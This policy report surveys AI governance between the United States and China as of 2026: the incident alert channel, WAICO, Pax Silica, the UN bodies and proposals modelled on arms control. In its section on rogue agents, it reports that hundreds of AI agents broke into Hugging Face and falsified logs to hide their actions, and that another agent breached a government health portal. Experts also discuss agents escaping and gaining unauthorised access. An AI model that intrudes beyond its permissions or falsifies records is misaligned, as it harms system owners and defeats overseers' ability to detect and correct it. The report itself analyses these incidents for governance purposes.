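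| Threatened sabotage | Which project is becoming dangerous, where it is and how to damage it | A government attacks a harmless project, attacks too late, or never finds the dangerous one |

Plan A requires less knowledge of a country's small computers and research groups than MIRI's draft does, but it depends on supervising much more powerful AI. Deterrence seems to need the least information because governments don't have to account for every chip, but they do have to judge a rival's most secret project correctly, probably from intelligence they can't show to anyone else.

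Mistakes are also easier to correct under an agreement. Inspectors who see a suspicious data centre can ask for records or another visit before their government restarts development. A government that relies on sabotage has no agreed way to ask, so it might have to choose between attacking and waiting. Both agreements still keep force in reserve, since MIRI's coalition could disrupt a forbidden project and Plan A leaves each side's data centres within the other's reach. But inspections would give a government a chance to find out that it was wrong before it used force.

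## What institutions have the rivals built so far?

As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and each leads a group of countries that the other has not joined. The United Nations also has two new bodies on AI. These institutions are much looser than Plan A or MIRI's draft agreement, and no government has adopted either proposal.

| Institution | Members | Who is outside | What they exchange | Inspection |
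|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | No country by rule | Summaries of published research | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Nobody | Views and experience | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia | The United States; no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 | Technology, training and policy advice | None announced |
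| Pax Silica | 24 or 25 signatories, including the United States, Japan, India and the EU | China | Investment, supply-chain plans and help with enforcing technology controls | None announced |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Everyone else | Warnings about incidents, and perhaps methods of testing models | None |

### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue in August 2025, without a vote. Each year, the panel summarises research on the opportunities and risks of AI, but it doesn't recommend policies. Governments are meant to discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so they can't discuss the uses that rivals fear most.

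The Trump administration turned against them. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China voted in favour, as did many American allies. Washington objected to the UN's involvement in AI as much as to China's.

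### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. WAICO will be based in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Arabic news site Arab48 lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

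Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its planned work fits that description, and very little of it concerns accidents or loss of control. WAICO will help countries share technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine, according to Klerk, a Russian business site.

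The number of signatories had risen to 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. But EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational.

*Waico*, a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. This is plausible, because a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and adopts Chinese technical standards will probably keep buying Chinese systems even if no treaty requires it.

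China has invited its rivals to join WAICO. It invited the European Commission in October, according to a Brussels report relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that in November Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China hoped the United States would join too. China gives up little by inviting them, since it is the host and wrote the original proposal. An American refusal also supports Beijing's complaint about exclusive groups.

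### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the State Department's project for securing the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says one of its aims is to reduce the world's dependence on China. According to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), seven countries signed the project's declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. A Philippine newspaper column, *Pax Silica* (2026), counts 24, plus Taiwan, which participates but hasn't signed.

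India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. At the ceremony Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the project, said "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026)). The EU joined in June (the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)).

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, on subjects such as supply chains and AI security. Each government still sets its own policies, so the declaration gives Washington a forum for persuading partners to tighten their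 controls but no power to compel them.

The project also covers domestic regulation. By August, 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes a declaration, apparently the same text, as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules. This is some of the best evidence for Gilad Abiri's argument that rivalry spreads deregulation between countries, because the United States attached a promise of light regulation to a group meant to reduce dependence on China. It isn't clear that any signatory dropped a rule as a result, since governments that already disliked strict rules had the most reason to sign.

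### The US-China talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to start them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi did agree that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their published accounts. The promise was narrow and had no means of verification, but it was clear, and each side could quote the other's text.

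The next advance came under Trump, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Bessent proposed that the two countries tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The official Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the talks as candid and constructive but didn't address the American proposal.

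Xi visited Washington later that week. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both in writing the next day, as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered trade, according to Mint. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports a similarly positive Chinese assessment two days later.

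Bessent described wider ambitions in a speech before he left for China in November. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would go further than warnings, because each side would learn something about how the other judges a model's safety. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he says the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi.

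It is unclear whether the November round took place. The presidents met on 19 November, but Reuters and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, didn't mention a session of the dialogue in their reports on the summit. Officials may have discussed its subjects at the summit instead of holding a separate meeting.

### The understanding on military decisions

The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.) He called the agreement an important result of the trip. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

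Those are different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack by a swarm of drones that choose their own targets. That would satisfy Bessent's second version, because a person launched the operation, but violate the first, because no person took part in choosing the targets.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarizes the Chinese text at greater length, and in that summary Xi's remarks on AI don't mention weapons or military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks.

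Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but nobody has published a text that either side could hold the other to. The understanding is therefore weaker than the Lima statement, though it covers far more than nuclear weapons.

Putting the Trump-Xi agreement on military AI into writing would raise hard questions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. The Pentagon's Maven system helped select so many targets in a day in Iran that one person approving them all without a break would have had less than 90 seconds for each. That person would be "involved", but might be doing little more than accepting the system's suggestions.

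Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Voice of America that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He said China's armed forces want to use AI to act faster than their opponents, so the pressure on commanders will be strong.

Inspectors would struggle to check any version of the promise, because a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a setting that the owner can change after the inspectors leave.

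### "Super Intelligence" or "AI"?

The US government uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the older name is inaccurate. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it.

China's Foreign Ministry answered that it "respects the US side's wording", but kept using "artificial intelligence", the term in the names of WAICO and the UN bodies. The ministry thus avoided a quarrel with Trump without committing China to anything.

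The difference could matter if the two sides ever draft detailed rules. An American official who warns of an "SI incident" might mean one involving superintelligence, as researchers use the word, or a faulty program in a hospital. If a Chinese negotiator used the researchers' definition, a promise never to let super intelligence direct a major military action would cover almost no weapon in use today.

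### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments haven't said which incidents would lead to an alert or what the alert would have to contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that an alert might follow serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country.

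Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts than Chan's. Agents may break into systems without doing serious damage, and a government warned about every break-in might stop paying attention. But if a warning required harm as serious as a hospital closing, it might arrive too late to be much use.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can report an accident without admitting bad intentions, but it is unlikely to announce its own attack. The channel is therefore best suited to accidents and to attacks by criminals. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

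A government must also know about an incident before it can send an alert. Triolo said both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, only state laws do this so far. Triolo also expected the channel to need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions. The obvious American choice, the government's testing centre, was short of money and leadership.

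Nobody has said what either side must do after an alert. China might expect the United States to shut down an American AI agent, explain how it escaped or pay for the damage. The side receiving the alert might not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had channels for such calls.

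Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Inspectors pose the same problem on a larger scale. To help China block an escaped agent, American officials might have to describe the software flaw it was using, and Chinese intelligence could then use that flaw against American computers.

### Rogue agents and the exclusion of chips

The governments had a new reason to talk in September because AI agents had started breaking into other people's systems. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

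Neither attack came from China or targeted it, but Beijing has reason to care. If a swarm of American agents entered Chinese government computers, officials there would see an attack coming from the United States and would have little time to work out whether anyone had ordered it. American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese agent. A quick warning could stop either country from retaliating for an accident, and sending one wouldn't require giving up any chips or models.

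This shared interest doesn't depend on trust. The sender wants the other side to know that the attack was an accident. The receiver may suspect a lie, but it can check parts of the message against activity on its own network. The channel could fail if the sender hides an incident out of embarrassment, as companies and governments often do.

The timing suggests that the incidents helped bring about the talks. According to Stanciuc, *Nikkei* reported in September that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. However, the two presidents were meeting anyway to settle tariffs, and they may have agreed to the talks partly to have something to announce.

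Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the September talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The American negotiators' decision to leave them out made a quick agreement easier, since each side could accept the channel without giving way on the main dispute. But it also removed the concession that China would probably value most in return for limits on its own AI.

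Washington kept to this separation in November. It tightened its rules on renting chips abroad three days before Trump met Xi. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Is this as far as the relationship can go?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Gan's model of a pause partly supports his argument, since it found agreements harder to maintain between countries with similar computing power.

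McGuire still sees value in dialogue as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has similarly limited hopes and calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but she thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

The Shenzhen meeting offers early evidence that mostly supports McGuire's judgement. The presidents apparently discussed military AI, which goes beyond a channel for accidents. But they didn't publish a commitment on it, and Trump used his visit to say that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

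A limit set by today's relationship could change. An AI accident that killed people in both countries might make leaders accept things they now refuse, but it might also make them blame each other.

### Countries outside the two powers

Most governments will never build a leading AI model, but they can choose whose chips and models they use. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) considers what this means for "middle powers", such as India, Japan, Canada and much of Europe, and finds that their freedom depends on how the great powers compete:

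- If both lock up their best models and chips for military reasons, a middle power must choose a patron. It has to be useful enough that the patron won't cut it off, and secure enough that secrets don't leak.
- If both mainly want to sell AI, a middle power needs something to pay with, and it can buy from either.
- If the United States restricts its best systems while China offers cheaper ones freely, the choice is hardest. A country that saves money by choosing China might later find that it needs the American systems it gave up.

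Pax Silica and WAICO look most like the third case. The United States offers trusted partners a place in the supply chain through Pax Silica, while China offers broad access and training through WAICO. But the United States also sells chips widely and has allowed some sales to China, so the two approaches overlap.

Kazakhstan has joined both groups. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica, and three weeks later it was among WAICO's founders. Its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. Neither group has so far forced its members to leave the other, which suggests that joining still commits a country to little.

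Joining the American side doesn't exempt a country from American controls on chip exports. Singapore was one of Pax Silica's first seven signatories, yet it is on the November list of countries to which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips. Indonesia and Brazil, which helped found WAICO, are on the same list. American officials evidently judged Singapore by the risk of chips leaking to China and gave little weight to its membership of Pax Silica.

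Alignment can also be unpopular at home. The Philippines has offered a 4,000-acre industrial centre under a framework agreement that its government expects to sign before the end of 2026. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that Thunberg, a climate activist, and several others oppose the plan, and that the site has been controversial because farming and fishing communities might lose their homes. The people who live there are concerned about land more than China. Supporters see the plan as investment for Philippine industry.

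Other governments want to depend less on both powers. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that treating AI as a security matter is driving countries to build their own industries, even if these cost more or work less well. It points to growing military AI industries in the EU, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine, and expects a more fragmented market in which one or two countries find it harder to dominate. It admits that this is speculative. Most of these countries would still need foreign chips, and South Korea, Israel and Britain have all joined Pax Silica, so countries can seek more independence while still aligning with one of the powers.

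Other countries have done less to build international bodies without either power. The UN is the closest they have to one, because small countries can outvote both powers there. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He also described WAICO as a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative, so he apparently doesn't see it as a threat to the UN's role.

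### Does rivalry explain what they built?

One might expect rivals to form exclusive groups and to sign thin agreements with each other, which require little and allow no inspection. Pax Silica and the ten-member network of AI institutes, which has no Chinese member, are both exclusive groups. The Spanish Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the American project as trying to draw a "political and material perimeter".

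Any country may join WAICO, but no G7 or EU member was among its first signatories. Rivalry also gives the leaders of both groups a reason to recruit. Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months, and WAICO grew from 29 signatories to 38 in four months. A country that both sides want can ask for investment or training in return for joining.

Rivalry can't be the only reason the agreements between Washington and Beijing are so limited. Pax Silica's members are mostly friendly with the United States, and they haven't agreed to inspect each other either. The UN bodies are limited too, even though nearly everyone supports them. Governments seem reluctant to bind themselves on AI, whoever the other party is.

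The lack of inspections also supports Coe and Vaynman's theory less than it seems to. Their theory is about limits on weapons, and an incident channel doesn't limit anything, so an inspector would have nothing to check. The military understanding fits the theory better because it contains a promise, and checking that promise would mean examining weapons that both armed forces want to hide. But nobody has reported that either side proposed inspections and the other refused.

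Rivals can start with modest agreements before they accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and didn't agree to let inspectors watch each other's missile factories until 1987. In between, they signed treaties that satellites could verify. The American and Chinese governments may find these middle steps harder with AI, because there is no equivalent of those satellites for most of what they would want to limit.

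The closest monitoring of AI computing across borders happens outside these institutions, through the monthly reports on foreign data centres that American export rules require. The United States can demand these reports without China's agreement because it controls the supply of chips.

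## Would a different framing produce better institutions?

A different framing of AI would produce better institutions only if it led governments to create ones they would agree to and keep. Critics of the rivalry framing have suggested five main alternatives. Ordinary regulation and arms control have worked in other fields, but there is less evidence that the remaining alternatives would work.

| Framing | Aim | What governments would build |
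|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Reduce harm at a reasonable cost | Domestic regulators, safety tests and liability rules |
| Threat to humanity | Keep humankind alive | Global institutions and limits that bind every country |
| Rivalry under rules | Keep the contest peaceful | A treaty of principles, like the one for outer space |
| Equivalent protection | Let different national rules work together | A way to recognise foreign rules that protect people equally well |
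| Arms control | Make war less likely and less destructive | Hotlines, shared safety methods and limits that both sides can check |

### Ordinary regulation

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the American government should regulate AI as it regulates drugs, toxic chemicals and cars, by weighing the costs and benefits of each rule. They accept that an American lead is worth having but would count it as one benefit among several.

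Arbel and Tokson also think a lead is worth less than officials suppose, because knowledge spreads. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and chip-printing machines have lasted for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and manufacturing skill.

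In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox offers aviation as a model, saying that regulation and shared learning made flying the safest way to travel. Aviation is good evidence that strict rules and technical progress can go together. However, airlines and regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and nobody could learn from an AI accident that killed everyone.

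A government can regulate its own companies without anyone else's consent, as California and the EU have done during the AI race, but it can't regulate a rival's army or stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model.

### A threat to all humanity

In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of an AI doomsday was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to talk about it. She had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction three years earlier.

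Sears argued that governments that took such warnings seriously might plan across generations, make societies more resilient, restrain themselves and share responsibility with global institutions. But he blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of earlier appeals of this kind. If he was right, this framing is least effective when rivalry is strong, which is also when it is most needed. An official can believe that AI might kill everyone and still conclude that his own country must build it first because he thinks it is the most responsible.

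Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation. Anyone who says that humanity could end is also suggesting that the system of sovereign states may have to change. Policymakers work within that system, so they tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something people can live with indefinitely. The two researchers find this pattern in the 1940s talks on controlling atomic energy and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

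Rivals have sometimes cooperated against a global danger. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals at a tolerable cost, whereas nobody has a substitute for powerful AI.

Lewis-Jones (2025), writing about nuclear weapons, argues that a state that ignores humanity's survival also endangers its own. He wants the great powers to repair their relations and move towards "common security". This is a reasonable goal, but it makes better relations a condition for common security, so common security can't be what produces them.

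An appeal to survival can also justify secrecy and exceptional powers. The title of Hobson and Corry's (2023) reply to Sears asks whether existential security means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". When the whole species is at stake, almost no measure looks excessive. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would ban some research and let a coalition disrupt other countries' projects. Officials enforcing it might act on intelligence they couldn't show to the people affected. For now, this warning rests on how states have used other threats, since governments have mostly justified exceptional measures on AI by pointing to national rivals.

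### The space race as a model

The Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* is a collection of essays published at Cambridge University in June 2026. The contributors worry less about whether the arms race story is accurate than about whether it will become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who leads the project behind the book and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, considers competition over AI inevitable. But she says there is no "finish line" and recommends the space race as an example of how diplomats can set rules for rivalry.

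Her main evidence is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which she had discussed in *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020). Two years before the first Moon landing, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries declared space exploration "the province of all mankind". The White House draws the opposite lesson from the same period, telling Americans in its 2025 plan to win the AI race "just like we won the space race".

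The treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but permits many other military activities, as Monocle points out. The superpowers gave up little by signing, because missiles on the ground could already deliver their nuclear weapons. They wanted anti-satellite weapons more, and their talks on limiting those failed. A UN working group is still trying to agree on recommendations to prevent an arms race in space. The treaty shows that rivals can agree on principles and give up weapons they don't much want. It doesn't show that they would do the same with military AI, which the armed forces on both sides want.

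In the anthology, Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, shows that domestic pressure can keep states in a race as much as any real need to compete. This complicates Harding's advice, because if domestic pressure sustains the race, better language from diplomats won't achieve much while politicians still win votes by promising to beat China.

The economist Diane Coyle worries about countries such as Britain, whose leaders may think they have to choose a side. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns these countries against complacency about new technology, which is partly an argument for competing harder. The contributors came together to challenge the arms race story, so their broad agreement is weak evidence that the story is wrong.

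### Different rules, equal protection

Aleksei Turobov, a colleague of Harding's, thinks the focus on two countries hides a lot of agreement elsewhere. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He found that they shared priorities, including data protection, accountable algorithms and help for workers, though he had expected them to split along geopolitical lines.

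He calls the rules of different bodies functionally equivalent if they achieve the same result by different means. His example is transparency:

- The Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC emphasises officials who keep the final say.
- ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them.
- The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local cultures.

Turobov says that all of these let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. Governments could then cooperate without copying each other's laws.

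His documents are good evidence of what the organisations say they want, but much weaker evidence that the rules protect people equally well, because someone can receive notice of a decision and still have no way to challenge it.

Somebody also has to judge whether two sets of rules are equivalent. The EU lets companies send personal data to countries it thinks protect the data well enough. Its highest court struck down two such arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The United States and China, which are rivals rather than allies, would probably have even more trouble judging whether their safety rules for powerful AI are equivalent.

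### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined their subject as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that could make war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for. They included informal understandings as well as treaties. They expected the superpowers' rivalry to continue and wanted to make it less dangerous, whereas the Baruch Plan had tried to remove the atomic bomb from it.

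American officials who thought this way would still regard China as a rival, but they would judge a proposal by whether it made an unwanted war or a disastrous accident less likely, even if it did nothing for the American lead. The new channel for AI incidents would easily pass that test.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain that both sides benefited from preventing an accident, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. Rivals might also be able to share a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself without permission, if researchers could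 explain it without revealing how to build a better model.

Limiting weapons is harder than sharing locks. RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers it commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The papers broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly.

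Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because its inspectors would see too many other secrets. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could give military systems a cryptographic mark, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and require them to keep records of their reasoning. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to buy military AI from members.

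Vaynman and Volpe find encouragement in the history of rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened silos and launched satellites from above ground, so observers could tell the two apart. But they put the missiles in silos to protect them from attack. A visible mark on a military AI system wouldn't protect it and might help an enemy find it. A state could also cheat by leaving the mark off, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian.

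The paper's evidence on companies is better. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because firms might have lost $600 million a year if other countries had shut them out of regulated markets. AI developers could have similar reasons to join a cartel. The cartel proposal is still only an outline, and Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if a secret lead would be short and give a limited advantage. People who expect superintelligence to give the winner lasting dominance reject that assumption.

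### Research that rivals could do together

Before they agree on limits, the two countries could work on the methods they would need to check them. Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint research on AI safety could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other important technology.
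- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Partners learn about each other's hardware, or hide a flaw that lets them fake compliance | Less challenging |
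| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side pushes for standards that favour its own industry | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it mostly confirms what someone has already claimed. Researchers who learn to prove the size of a training run don't learn how to train a better model. Rivals also have a reason to develop verification systems together, since neither would trust a system the other had designed alone. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these systems in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

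A Cold War precedent for cooperation between rivals is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. It helped negotiators make progress on limiting such tests. Chinese and American scientists already cooperate on AI safety. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans.

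The ranking is based on expert judgement rather than a trial, and the experts didn't compare the benefits of working in each area. Still, it suggests Washington and Beijing have started in a sensible place. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident falls under protocols. Treasury Secretary Bessent's hope of exchanging methods for testing unreleased models falls under evaluations, where officials would need to be more careful. For example, testers have found that telling a model to "think step by step" can greatly improve its answers, and a rival could use such a discovery immediately.

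### The case for keeping the rivalry framing

The rivalry framing is partly accurate. China's armed forces want advanced AI, and Anthropic has evidence that Chinese companies copied from its models. Harding and Turobov both accept that the competition is real. An official who described AI only as a shared problem would struggle to explain why companies should guard their model weights from foreign spies. These facts justify calling China a rival, but they don't show that the competition has an end point that one side can reach first.

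Fear of a rival can also raise money quickly. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and within a year Congress had created NASA and voted new funds for science education. Even the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*, which doubts that the AI race has an end, credits the space race with landmark achievements. Some of the money raised this way goes to defence against spying, as when Congress paid to remove Huawei's equipment. There is less reason to expect such money to reach AI safety. In 2026 the Pentagon's request for autonomous warfare was more than 5,000 times the funding of the American centre that tests AI models.

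Supporters also hope that a lead will give the United States bargaining power. The INF Treaty offers some support for this, because the Americans had started deploying new missiles in Western Europe in 1983 and could offer to remove them. But Gorbachev also wanted better relations, so it is hard to say how much the missiles contributed to the agreement. On AI, Washington's export controls are a strong bargaining chip, but it left them out of the September 2026 talks. Nobody yet knows what China would offer in return for looser controls.

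A government may not even know whether it is ahead, or by how much, because it may not know what its rival has stolen. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* cites Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps makes a more unusual argument for racing. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and that a fast, open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which governments are unlikely to offer once they believe they are racing.

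Another contributor, Karl Mueller, advises a country that is ahead not to oversell the military power of AGI to a nervous rival, because leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe. Washington could follow this advice without giving up its export controls or military research, but Mueller warns that rivals will pay more attention to its actions than its words. He also thinks the government has little influence on this subject compared with AI companies, which attract investors by saying that AGI will change everything.
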